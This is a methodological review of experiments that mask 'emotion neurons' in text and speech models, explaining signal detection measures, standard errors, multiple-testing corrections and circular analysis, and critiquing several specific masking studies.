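The "anger" columns contain the missing information. The hit rate $H$ is the share of angry texts that the model labels angry, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of other texts that it labels angry. Precision is the share of "anger" answers that are correct. In the example, the mask lowers the false-alarm rate from 40/200 to 15/200 and raises precision from 80/120 to 60/75.

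Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each text gives the model some amount of evidence for anger, and that the model answers "anger" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.8) = 0.84$. The sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the average evidence from angry texts and from other texts, measured in standard deviations. The criterion $c$ is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A positive $c$ means the model is biased against answering "anger".

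The last column below adds a second invented mask, which costs just as many hits but leaves the false alarms where they were.

| | No mask | Reluctance | Lost recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 40 of 200 | 15 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Precision | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| $d'$ | 1.68 | 1.69 | 1.09 |
| $c$ | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Both masks have a self-effect of −20, but only the second lowers $d'$. It also raises $c$, even though the model's threshold has not moved, because angry texts now provide weaker evidence. This shifts the midpoint from which $c$ is measured away from the threshold. A higher $c$ therefore does not prove that only answer bias has changed unless $d'$ has stayed the same.

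*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. In that study, changing the instructions affected how readily models refused more than how well they told the two kinds of request apart. The study also corrects for rates of 0 or 1, for which $z$ is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of texts, so zero false alarms in 200 texts become 0.5/201.

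The formulas assume that the evidence varies equally for angry and other texts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested the equivalent assumption for correct and incorrect answers, and it failed in every model. If the spreads are equal, a plot of $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ at different thresholds has a slope of 1, but the slopes were between 0.52 and 0.84. With a slope of 0.6, raising the threshold until false alarms fall from 20% to 7.5% would increase the calculated $d'$ from 1.68 to 1.92, although the evidence has not changed. Small changes in $d'$ measured at a single threshold are therefore hard to interpret.

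### Answer probabilities

Using the model's probabilities avoids the dependence on one threshold. Take a model that chooses between "anger" and "sadness", and give each text the score

$$\ell = \ln P(\text{anger}) - \ln P(\text{sadness})$$

Three angry texts have scores of 2, 1 and −0.5, and three sad texts have scores of 0.4, −1.2 and −2.2. The model answers "anger" when the score is positive, so it gets two texts of each kind right. With a mask that subtracts 1.5 from every score, it gets one angry text and all three sad texts right. But this mask doesn't change the order of the scores, so if we pair each angry text with each sad one, the angry text has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs with or without the mask. A mask that subtracted 1.5 only from the angry texts' scores would reduce this to six.

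The share of correctly ordered pairs is known as the AUC, the area under the curve of hits against false alarms. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) converts it to a sensitivity with $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\mathrm{AUC})$. Laubrock asked models whether a text came from a human or an AI, and tried to bias them by reordering the two answers or stating what share of the texts was AI-written. If signal detection theory describes the models' judgements, these changes should shift the criterion and leave the sensitivity unchanged. Laubrock also points out that a bias cannot push sensitivity below zero. If a model's scores rank sad texts as angrier than angry ones, bias therefore cannot be the cause.

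For emotion masks, the most informative quantity may be the change in $\ell$ on each text. If masking only makes the model reluctant to answer "anger", $\ell$ should drop equally on angry, sad and neutral texts. If the neurons carry evidence of anger, it should drop more on angry texts. When the options are numbered, the probability of "anger" is the probability of the number assigned to it in that prompt. Averaging over several option orders removes most of the influence of the numbers themselves.

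### What shuffling the options controls

Language models can be biased toward certain answers regardless of the question. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and traced the problem mainly to a bias toward certain option labels, such as "A". A model can also be biased toward a position in the list, for example the last option because it read that one most recently. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. Since D was always last, the test could not separate the effect of the letter from the effect of the position.

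Zhao and colleagues shuffle the emotions among the numbered options for every clip, which spreads both preferences evenly over the emotions. Because the model answers with a number, a mask also cannot lower the score just by making the word "anger" harder to output.

Neither measure removes a preference for the category. The model must match its judgement to one of the listed emotions before giving a number, and masking neurons might make "anger" a less likely match wherever it appears in the list. In their study of speech and faces, Zhao and colleagues accept that neurons in late layers may partly encode the choice of answer. They doubt that these neurons encode only answer words, because they shuffled the options, asked for a letter and found that masks selected on faces affected the same emotion in speech. This transfer suggests that the neurons are not tied to details of faces. But both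 tasks offer the same five categories, so neurons that merely favoured "anger" as an answer would transfer just as well.

The accuracies in that study fit either explanation, since deactivation lowered performance on the masked emotion and slightly raised it on the others. Comparing the size of the losses and gains is a rough check. A full table of answers would be much better, and would also show which answers replaced the correct ones. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that masked models still answered in the required format but chose other plausible options. A column for invalid answers would identify masks that break the format. Researchers could also include clips without any emotion. If a mask biases the model against answering "anger", it should reduce "anger" answers on those clips too.

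### The standard error of one cell

Suppose a mask is tested on 200 angry clips. It makes 16 answers newly wrong and 10 newly right, and the other 174 stay as they were. The change in accuracy is (10 − 16)/200 = −3 points. Give each clip −1 if it became wrong, +1 if it became right and 0 otherwise. With $w$ newly wrong and $r$ newly right answers among $n$ clips, the standard error of the average is

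$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{w + r - \frac{(w-r)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{26 - 0.18}}{200} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −8 to +2 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. A sign test gives a similar result. If the mask had no systematic effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 would occur about a third of the time.

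This calculation is paired because it compares the two runs' answers to each clip. If accuracy fell from 50% to 47%, treating the runs as separate samples would give a standard error of 5 points. Miller (2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free" in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, since it needs no extra data. But the paired calculation requires the answers to individual clips, so readers cannot reconstruct it from two published accuracies.

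The emotion studies usually make the model's answers deterministic, so that repeating a run gives the same result, but the standard error is still above zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from generating different answers to the same question from the noise from sampling a particular set of questions. Deterministic answers remove only the first kind and may increase the second, because a 51% preference for the correct answer then earns a full point. In an example by Miller, where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding each one to 0 or 1 triples the variance between questions.

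The formula also assumes the clips are independent. If they come from a few speakers, a mask that disrupts one speaker's voice may change many answers at once. With ten clips per speaker and a correlation of 0.2 between answer changes for the same speaker, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the standard error rises from 2.5 to about 4.3 points. Miller found a threefold increase in the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

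Sampling error matters more for steering than for ablation. Ablation self-effects of −11 to −15 points are several standard errors from zero even with 200 clips per emotion. Steering Qwen2.5-Omni with MAD masks raised accuracy on the IEMOCAP collection by 0.9 points, averaged over five emotions and 1,000 clips. If steering changed 5% of the answers, the standard error would be about 0.7 points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, cites earlier work showing that many language test sets are too small for the effects researchers claim. An experimenter needs about 1,100 clips per emotion to have an 80% chance of detecting a true change of 3 points when 13% of answers change.

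### Many cells and one gap

A matrix for five emotions has 25 cells. If no mask had any effect and the cells were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{25}$, or 72%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each cell needs $p < 0.002$. The Holm method, which Laubrock uses, applies this limit to the smallest p-value and looser limits to the rest, so it misses fewer real effects than Bonferroni.

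*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without correction for multiple tests, parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond. The paper makes the same point using a language model with random weights. Among many measures of the model's activity on 300 film-review sentences, some correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. Likewise, high selector scores for emotion neurons are not evidence unless the neurons are also tested on new examples.

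Choosing one number in advance, such as the average gap, is often better than testing 25. Averaging also reduces noise. If each self-effect has a standard error of 2.5 points, the average over five emotions has a standard error of 1.1. But an average of −12 could come from −12 on every emotion or from −60 on one and zero on the other four. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* found the largest and most stable effects for anger, happiness and sadness, and weaker, more variable ones for fear and neutral.

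Averaging over datasets also leaves it uncertain how far the result generalises. In the speech study by Zhao and colleagues, ConAct masks lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on each mask's own emotion by 13.5, 19.6 and 7.4 points in three collections. Although accuracy clearly fell in all three, they are a very small sample of possible collections, and a 95% interval for the average change over all such collections would run from about −29 to +2 points. More clips from the same three collections would hardly narrow this interval.

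For one mask, the standard error of the gap follows from those of its cells, because each column uses different clips. With five emotions and 2.5 points per cell, it is $2.5\sqrt{1 + 1/4} \approx 2.8$. The average gap over all masks is more complicated, since every clip appears in five rows. A bootstrap handles this:

1. Draw 200 clips of each emotion with replacement from the original 200, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If clips share speakers, draw whole speakers.
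2. Keep each clip's answers without a mask and under every mask together.
3. Recalculate the matrix and the average gap.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

The same procedure gives intervals for $d'$, but narrow intervals need a lot of data. With the 100 angry and 200 other texts of the first example, each $d'$ has a standard error of about 0.18. These intervals treat the masks as fixed. To include the uncertainty about which neurons belong in the masks, the experimenter also has to resample the selection clips and rerun the selector each time.

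A permutation test checks whether the masks match their emotions better than an arbitrary pairing would. It keeps the matrix unchanged but reassigns the masks' emotion labels, so that the anger mask might count as the fear mask, and calculates the average gap for every possible pairing. The p-value is the share of pairings, including the real one, with a gap at least as negative as the real one. Even for a perfect matrix, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/6 with three emotions, which allow only six pairings, or 0.008 with five, which allow 120. Unlike the shuffled-label masks described earlier, this test needs no new masks. It cannot rule out answer bias, because masks that each make the model less likely to answer with their own emotion would also pass easily.

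### Separate data for selection, tuning and measurement

All these calculations assume that the test clips had no influence on the choice of mask. Using the same data to select something and then measure it is called double dipping, or circular analysis. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues checked 134 brain-imaging papers from five leading journals and found circular analysis in 42% of them (*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, 2009).

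Using test data to select what a classifier is trained on can inflate its accuracy. In one experiment, researchers had volunteers in a scanner judge pictures of objects, in one task by whether the object was animate and in another by whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to select the small volumes of brain tissue that responded differently between conditions, then trained a classifier on half the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified the task with over 90% accuracy, and did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain data. When the researchers used only independent data for the selection, accuracy on the task fell to chance for both the real and the random data. The classifier could still identify the category of object from the real data with about 75% accuracy.

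Emotion masks are somewhat less exposed to this error, because researchers select neurons by how they fire and test them by how the answers change. But a neuron may have entered the anger mask because it responds to two speakers who happen to be angry in the selection clips. Masking it would then hurt performance on those clips and perhaps on no others. Accuracy on the selection clips also starts at 100%, since researchers keep only clips the model answered correctly, so masking any neurons can only lower it. Zhao and colleagues avoid both problems by testing on clips held out from selection.

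Tuning also requires its own data. Zhao and colleagues chose a mask size of 0.5% after comparing matrices for several sizes, and they don't describe a third set of clips for this. If five mask sizes had no real effect and their results had independent errors with a standard error of 2.5 points, the most negative result would average about −3 points. The true distortion is smaller because larger masks contain the smaller ones, so their errors are similar. This distortion cannot explain self-effects of −11 to −15 points, but it could explain a difference of one or two points between selectors. The risk is greater when someone enlarges a mask until accuracy falls.

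Specialists disagree about how serious double dipping, or circular analysis, usually is. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues) presents five specialists' separate answers to the same questions. Vul calls circular estimates of an effect's size meaningless. Nichols thinks that circularity often exaggerates an effect but rarely creates one from nothing, and he considers uncorrected multiple testing a larger source of false findings. He adds that budgets seldom allow one group of subjects for finding an effect and another for measuring it. That objection is weak for language models, because running another few hundred test clips costs almost nothing if labelled recordings exist.

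They also differ on what makes two datasets independent. Nichols accepts only data from different people when the conclusion concerns people in general. By that standard, different clips from the same speakers are not enough, and an anger mask should be tested on new speakers, preferably from another collection. Where data are scarce, cross-validation is a compromise. The experimenter selects neurons using four fifths of the speakers, tests the mask on the remaining fifth, and repeats the process until every speaker has been in a test set. The experimenter must select the neurons again in each round, because a mask chosen once from all the speakers would reintroduce the circularity.

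## Masking experiments on text models

Two research groups zeroed "disgust neurons" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy on disgust fell by 58.89 points in the experiment by Lee and colleagues but rose by 3.47 points in the one by Zheng and colleagues. Both groups say they selected the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the lowest entropy, so the difference probably comes from the texts, the prompts or details of the selection. Neither group reports results for a random mask in the main text or an appendix, whereas Zhao and colleagues averaged results over five random masks in their speech experiments.

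### The synthetic dialogues

Lee and colleagues wanted texts that each convey exactly one emotion. GPT-4o expanded a list of 315 topics to 5,040 by repeatedly suggesting related terms, such as "Los Angeles" for "New York". Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote ten short dialogues between two characters for every combination of topic and emotion, 302,400 in total. Three language models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, labelled the emotion of each dialogue. Lee and colleagues kept a dialogue if at least two of the three labels matched the intended emotion. This left 293,715 dialogues. They used 95% of these to find the neurons and 5% to test the masks.

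The final counts suggest that the filter also changed some labels. Gemini wrote 50,400 dialogues per emotion, but the dataset contains 55,054 for happiness and only 38,709 for surprise. Surprise lost 11,691 dialogues, but the filter removed only 8,685 across all emotions, so at least 3,000 dialogues written to convey surprise must now have another label. Many of them are probably labelled happiness, so some "happiness neurons" may respond to pleasant surprises. The filter also favours dialogues that language models classify easily, which helps explain why accuracy before masking was above 93% for both emotions whose exact scores appear in the text.

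If the 5% split is even, disgust is tested on about 2,500 dialogues, and the standard error of the 58.89-point drop is only about 1 point. But the paper does not mention keeping each topic in one part of the split. With up to 60 dialogues per topic, a random split would put most topics in both parts, so the results would apply to new dialogues by the same author on familiar topics.

### Uneven effects in two models

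In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. The happiness mask barely changed accuracy on happiness, and the anger mask slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, the surprise mask cut accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%, while the disgust mask barely changed accuracy on disgust.

The number of masked neurons does not explain this pattern. The 8B masks contain 1,882 neurons for anger, 1,598 for disgust and 1,320 for happiness, each 0.3 to 0.4% of the model's neurons. The anger mask is the largest of these, yet it did not harm the model's performance on anger. In the 70B model, the surprise mask is the smallest of the six, with 4,976 neurons, or about 0.2% of the total.

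Lee and colleagues also masked the 70B model's neurons in one range of layers at a time. They report that accuracy on surprise fell by 4.15% with the bottom layers masked, 10.46% with the middle layers masked and 20.75% with all layers masked. These appear to be relative changes, since the drop from 93.17% to 73.83% is 19.34 points, or about 20.75% of the initial accuracy. In percentage points, the three drops would be about 3.9, 9.7 and 19.3, and no single range accounts for the full effect.

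For disgust, masking only the top layers lowered accuracy by 1.63%, masking only the bottom layers sometimes raised it, and masking all layers left it nearly unchanged. The disgust mask may therefore include both neurons that help and neurons that hinder, and their effects may cancel when all layers are masked.

The researchers then enlarged the masks from 1% to 5%. They apparently did this by selecting more of the model's neurons, since the 1% result for surprise matches the result with the original mask. Accuracy on surprise fell by more than 20% with the smallest mask and by only 21 to 22% with larger ones. The neurons that mattered for surprise were already in the 1% mask, and only smaller masks could show whether there were thousands of them or a handful. The effect on anger grew slowly, from about −2% to between −4% and −5%. General damage would also grow slowly, so without results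 for random masks of each size, it is hard to distinguish from an effect specific to anger.

### What happened to disgust

The other masks provide a rough control for the large drop on disgust in the 8B model. The anger mask removes more neurons than the disgust mask, chosen by the same selector, yet the model still labels angry dialogues at least as well as before. So removing this many low-entropy neurons does not in itself prevent the model from reading a dialogue and naming an emotion. But almost any mask might hurt the model's performance on disgust.

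Any mask could lower accuracy on disgust, even if initial accuracy was high, because the model may have preferred "disgust" to "anger" only by small margins. Lee and colleagues plot accuracy on every emotion under every mask, but their discussion of the drop in disgust accuracy relies on the disgust mask. Comparing it with accuracy on disgust under the other five masks would settle the question.

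The errors also help distinguish damage to one emotion from damage to performance in general. An appendix breaks down the wrong answers under each mask, and those on disgust dialogues are mostly "anger". The model got only 3.89% of these dialogues wrong before masking and 62.78% afterwards, so the mask must have caused more than nine in ten of the errors. If the model had lost the ability to follow the instruction, its wrong answers would probably be more varied. The breakdown is much less informative for anger because accuracy on anger did not fall, so the model may make the same errors without the mask.

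The disgust mask may have removed evidence that separates disgust from anger, or it may have made the model less likely to answer "disgust" for any dialogue. The second effect should also raise accuracy on anger, because the model would mislabel fewer angry dialogues as disgust.

### Neurons in more than one mask

Lee and colleagues report an overlap of 48% between the anger and disgust neurons in the 8B model and 43% in the 70B model. Happiness overlaps with anger and disgust by only 4 to 8% in the 8B model. The ratio is the same in both directions although the sets differ in size, so it cannot simply be the share of one emotion's neurons that also belong to the other. If it is the share of the smaller set, anger and disgust have 0.48 × 1,598 ≈ 770 neurons in common. If it is the intersection divided by the union, the number $x$ of shared neurons satisfies

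$$\frac{x}{1882 + 1598 - x} = 0.48, \qquad x \approx 1130$$

Some overlap is inevitable, because all six sets come from the same pool of about 4,590 low-entropy neurons. If membership were random, anger and disgust would share about 655 neurons (1,882 × 1,598 / 4,590), so their observed overlap is higher than chance, but perhaps not by much. The separation of happiness is more striking, because anger and happiness would share about 540 neurons by chance but share at most about 240.

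The overlap may also explain why masking the anger neurons improved accuracy on anger. The anger mask contains 48% to 71% of the disgust neurons. If those neurons promote the answer "disgust", masking them would correct some of the model's errors on angry dialogues that it had mislabelled as disgust. In that case, the anger mask should also considerably lower accuracy on disgust. If it doesn't, the neurons responsible for the large drop must be mainly among the 470 to 830 that are in the disgust mask but not the anger mask.

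Lee and colleagues argue instead that high overlap does not guarantee that one emotion's neurons can replace another's, since performance on disgust fell even though disgust shares many neurons with anger. But the disgust mask removes those shared neurons too, so only neurons outside the mask can compensate. High overlap is a reason to expect that masking one emotion's neurons will strongly affect the other emotion, but it reveals little about how well the model can compensate for the loss.

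### Testing the compensation explanation

Lee and colleagues suggest that when a mask has no effect, other neurons compensate. They caution that unchanged accuracy does not prove that a model has no neurons for the emotion. This is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't measure compensation, and several other explanations fit equally well. Happiness may be easy to recognise because it is the only clearly positive emotion of the six, so a model that recognises a dialogue as pleasant has few other answers to choose from. The selector may also have chosen neurons that rarely fire, which tends to happen when neurons are selected by entropy without a strict minimum firing rate.

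Each explanation predicts a different result for the happiness mask:

| Explanation | Measurement | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Other neurons compensate | Lead of "happiness" over the next answer, with later layers first free to react and then held at their normal activations | The lead falls much further when later layers cannot react |
| The selector chose unimportant neurons | Size of the masked neurons' output on happy dialogues | Close to zero |
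| Happiness has a large margin | Lead of "happiness" with and without the mask | The lead shrinks but stays positive |
| Helpful and harmful neurons cancel | Accuracy after masking neurons that promote "happiness" and neurons that oppose it separately | One mask lowers accuracy and the other raises it |
| Answer bias hides a loss | "Happiness" answers on dialogues about other emotions | False alarms increase |

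The results across model sizes make compensation less plausible as a general explanation. It would have to be almost complete for disgust in the 70B model and nearly absent in the 8B model. This is possible, since a larger model has more spare neurons, but the explanation did not predict which emotions masking would impair. Measuring the output of the masked neurons would be an easy first test, because other neurons don't need to compensate for ones that contribute nothing.

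### Accuracy gains after zeroing

Zheng and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations labeled by hand for emotion, and tested the masks again on IEMOCAP. Llama can't process speech, so the dialogues must have been text. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion each mask targets. "Average" means replacing masked activations with the average of the other neurons in the layer.

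| Emotion | Zeroing | Average | Adaptive | Zeroing, IEMOCAP | Adaptive, IEMOCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 | +3.24 | −7.31 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 | +5.11 | −6.83 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 | +4.39 | −10.25 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 | +2.37 | −6.37 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 | −3.72 | −12.39 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 | +1.68 | −11.65 |

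Zeroing raised accuracy on five of the six emotions. The paper does not give the number of test examples, so some of the smaller gains could be noise. But the effect has the same direction on IEMOCAP for all six emotions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Zheng and colleagues suspect that groups of neurons with complementary functions take over when the selected neurons are masked. This could explain why accuracy doesn't fall. But for accuracy to rise, the other neurons would have to do better than the ones they replace, and experiments on the Hydra effect usually found only partial recovery.

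The selected neurons may instead have been hindering the model. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) divides neurons into "good" ones, which help with a task, and "bad" ones, which interfere with it. Its method doubles the activations of good neurons and zeroes those of bad ones to improve performance, and does the reverse to worsen it. An entropy selector doesn't distinguish the two kinds, so the anger mask could include a neuron that fires mainly on angry texts but promotes the answer "disgust", and removing that neuron would help the model recognize anger.

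Each mask could also raise accuracy by biasing the model toward answering with that mask's emotion. The paper doesn't say whether accuracy on anger covers only angry texts or other texts too. If it covers only angry texts, this bias would look like better recognition.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that accuracy on this task is easy to raise. Zheng and colleagues selected neurons for metaphor, hyperbole, humour and sarcasm, then added activations recorded on rhetorical texts while the model classified emotions. This improved accuracy on most emotions, and hyperbole improved it on all six. Since zeroing, averaging and adding activations all tend to raise accuracy, the unmasked model may have a systematic fault, such as a strong preference for one answer, that many disturbances reduce. Masking a few random sets of neurons would show whether the gains have anything to do with emotion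 neurons.

The two groups also disagree about where the neurons are. In the 8B model, Lee and colleagues find most emotion neurons in the middle layers, while Zheng and colleagues report little activity in the first 25 of 32 layers and a sharp rise after that. If both selectors had found the neurons the model generally uses for emotions, the locations should roughly agree. Different texts could explain the difference, as could the missing normalisation in the entropy formula that Zheng and colleagues print.

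### How adaptive masking differs from zeroing

Zheng and colleagues regard the gains after zeroing as a failure of the masking method, and propose adaptive masking, the attenuation method described earlier, to solve it. Adaptive masking weakens the top 10% of neurons by activation difference, and raises the selection threshold τ and the strength α until accuracy falls on a development set. It differs from zeroing in the selector, the size of the mask, the substitute values and the tuning all at once. The entropy rule selects 1% of the neurons, about 4,600 for all emotions together, while the adaptive rule can select up to 10%, or 46,000, for a single emotion. If all neurons were equally active, weakening 10% of them by 40%, as in the earlier example with α = 0.5, would remove as much activation as zeroing 4% of them. Adaptive masking might therefore have lowered accuracy, when zeroing did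 not, simply because it removed more activation. The paper does not report what happens when the adaptive neurons are set to zero, or when the entropy-selected neurons are only weakened.

The feedback step is also odd because raising τ should exclude neurons and so weaken the mask, which leaves only α to strengthen it. The paper states no upper limit for α. When α exceeds 1, the formula reverses the sign of activations in neurons near their maximum instead of just weakening them, which could disrupt later layers more than zeroing does.

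### Whether a tuned drop is evidence

Accuracy fell on all six emotions, but this is weak evidence for emotion neurons because the procedure searches for damage. Zheng and colleagues kept the test sets out of the tuning and used them only once, for the final results. The masks also lowered accuracy by 6.37 to 12.39 points on IEMOCAP, a collection that played no part in the tuning, so the procedure did not merely exploit peculiarities of the development texts. The masks could still be causing general damage, however, since that would carry over to new texts just as well.

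The feedback rule also can't explain the size of the drops by itself. As described, it stops as soon as accuracy is even a fraction of a point lower than before, yet accuracy on the test set fell by 8 to 14 points. Perhaps the first setting already caused a large drop and no tuning was needed. The paper doesn't report the final values of α or the number of rounds, so readers can't check this.

If the researchers ran the same tuning on random masks and on masks for other emotions, they could compare how strong each mask must be to cause the same drop in performance. Suppose the anger mask lowers the anger score by 10 points at α = 0.4. If a random mask of the same size causes that drop only at α = 0.9, the anger neurons are more important for anger than most. If it also does so at 0.4, the selected neurons are no more important for anger than random ones. The researchers should also fix α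 and test each mask on every emotion, since a mask tuned to reduce performance on anger may reduce it equally on everything else.

Zheng and colleagues had ten masks and ten matching categories of test texts, covering six emotions and four rhetorical devices. Testing every mask on every category would have filled a matrix of 100 cells, but for each masking method they report only the ten on the diagonal, where each mask is tested on its own category. The adaptive results are therefore as consistent with masks that impair performance in general as with masks that impair a specific category.

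Their steering results have a similar limitation. They measure success as the share of all texts that the model assigns to the target emotion after they strengthen that emotion's neurons. This share rose for every emotion, but a bias towards the target answer would also raise it.

### Masking up to half of a layer

Cross-effects on text are available from Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They tested BERT and GPT-2, two older models that had additional training on the classification task, and Llama-3.2-3B, which had only a few examples in its prompt. What they call neurons are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model. For each of six emotions, they zeroed the coordinates with the largest average absolute values on texts of that emotion. The effects in this table are averages over emotions, in percentage points, leaving out the most extreme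 values:

| Model | Coordinates zeroed | Self-effect | Average cross-effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 50% | −29.1 | +1.3 | −30.4 |
| GPT-2 | 50% | −73.5 | −10.3 | −63.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30% | −79.5 | −69.6 | −9.9 |

Masking neurons in BERT mainly affects one emotion, whereas in Llama the effect on performance is nearly general. This difference may come more from BERT's extra training than from how the models process emotion. Training on six fixed labels probably organizes BERT's last layers around those labels, so that some coordinates act almost directly on one answer. In Llama, the coordinates used for emotion are also used for every other kind of text.

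The BERT mask is less specific than accuracy suggests. Accuracy on the other emotions rose by 1.3 points, but the average probability that BERT gave to the correct answer fell by 26.5 points, from 87.6% to 61.1%. This drop did not lower accuracy because the correct answer usually still had the highest probability. On the masked emotion, the probability fell much further, by 63.3 points, so the effect is partly specific even by this measure.

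Llama's accuracy on the other emotions fell to about 13%, below the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 53% to 52.6%, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text (the exponential of the next-token loss) rose from 7.0 to 11.6. If knowledge questions had been the only control, the masks would have appeared to leave the model's other abilities intact, even though they damaged both its general text prediction and its recognition of every emotion.

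Haider and colleagues zeroed 20% of the coordinates after the second layer of GPT-2. The mask for one emotion raised accuracy on that emotion from 93.3% to 98.6%, but lowered average accuracy on the other five from 93.1% to 11.2%. The masked model probably had an extreme answer bias, giving that emotion as its answer to almost every text. A reader who saw only the mask's self-effect of +5.3 points might conclude that it had slightly improved recognition.

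To reduce side effects, the researchers also tried zeroing a coordinate only when its value lies in the range typical of the target emotion (within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean). In Llama, this reduced the average loss on other emotions from 69.6 to 59.4 points without weakening the self-effect. The improvement is modest because the emotions' ranges overlap heavily. The overlap exceeds 75% in about 42% of the comparisons between two emotions in Llama, compared with 12% in BERT.

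Range masking also makes the self-cross gap harder to interpret. It switches off nearly all the selected coordinates on texts of the target emotion, but fewer on other texts. Because the intervention is stronger on the target texts, even coordinates that matter equally for every emotion could produce a matrix that looks emotion-specific. A fair control would zero the same number of coordinates on every text.

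## Masking experiments on speech and face recognition

Research on speech and faces includes several comparisons that the main experiments on text lack. Zhao and colleagues tested each mask on every emotion, compared four methods of selecting neurons, and also tested random masks. Their speech study dates from January 2026 and appeared at ACL in July. The group added faces in a second study in August.

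### Three models and three speech collections

The speech study covers Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, which take a recording as input and answer in text. The recordings come from IEMOCAP, in which ten actors perform scripted and improvised dialogues; MELD, which consists of clips from the television series *Friends*; and MSP-Podcast, which contains podcast excerpts. All three collections include anger, happiness, sadness and neutral, and the fifth category is frustration in IEMOCAP and surprise in the other two. The researchers held out 200 test clips per emotion (500 for MSP-Podcast) and selected neurons using other clips that the model had labelled correctly.

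The table gives the effect of zeroing 0.5% of the neurons, in percentage points, averaged over the three collections. A random mask has no source emotion, so it has only one value per model.

| Model | Accuracy on | Random | LAP | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | own emotion | +0.32 | −7.62 | +1.04 | −13.09 | −13.50 |
| | other emotions | | −7.33 | +0.04 | +0.19 | +1.75 |
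| Kimi-Audio | own emotion | −0.51 | +0.27 | −0.81 | −13.63 | −11.65 |
| | other emotions | | −0.55 | −0.92 | −1.27 | +0.44 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | own emotion | −0.13 | −34.62 | −6.49 | −15.17 | −14.63 |
| | other emotions | | −35.30 | −1.88 | −1.96 | +0.70 |

The ConAct masks for Qwen2.5-Omni come close to the specific pattern, lowering performance on their target emotion by 13.50 points and raising it slightly on the others. The LAP masks for Audio Flamingo 3 produce the generic pattern, lowering performance by about 35 points on every emotion.

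These LAP masks probably did more than make the model confuse emotions. Audio Flamingo 3 labelled 49.4% of the MELD clips correctly without a mask, and the published changes imply about 12% with one. Guessing would give 20%, as would always replying "3", because the researchers shuffled the options. Many replies must therefore have been unusable, unless the usable ones were right less often than guesses would be. If the usable replies were as accurate as guesses, about 40% of all replies were unusable. The researchers' program searches each reply for an option number, a number word or an emotion's name, and marks the reply invalid if it finds none. The paper does not report how often this happened.

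Results from the same model also show why uniform random masks are a weak control. LAP masks lowered performance by 35 points and random masks by 0.13, although both remove the same number of neurons. For MAD and ConAct, masks for other emotions are a better control because they probably have similar firing rates. In Audio Flamingo 3, ConAct masks for the wrong emotion did not lower performance on average, while masks for the right emotion lowered it by 14.63 points. Firing rate is therefore unlikely to explain the average result. It could still matter for a single emotion whose neurons are unusually active, but only a random mask matched for firing rate would reveal this.

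### How the selectors compare

The results broadly fit what the formulas predict. LAP masks harmed performance in general in two models and were nearly harmless in the third. LAPE masks did little except in Audio Flamingo 3, where they had a weak emotion-specific effect. In all three models, MAD masks harmed other emotions more than ConAct masks did, by 1.6 to 2.7 points, as expected because MAD accepts neurons shared between emotions.

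Whether ConAct is better than MAD depends on the measure. ConAct has a wider self-cross gap in Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3, while MAD has a slightly wider one in Kimi-Audio. Part of ConAct's gap comes from gains on other emotions, which could be due to answer bias. In Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, MAD masks caused a larger loss on their own emotion than ConAct masks did.

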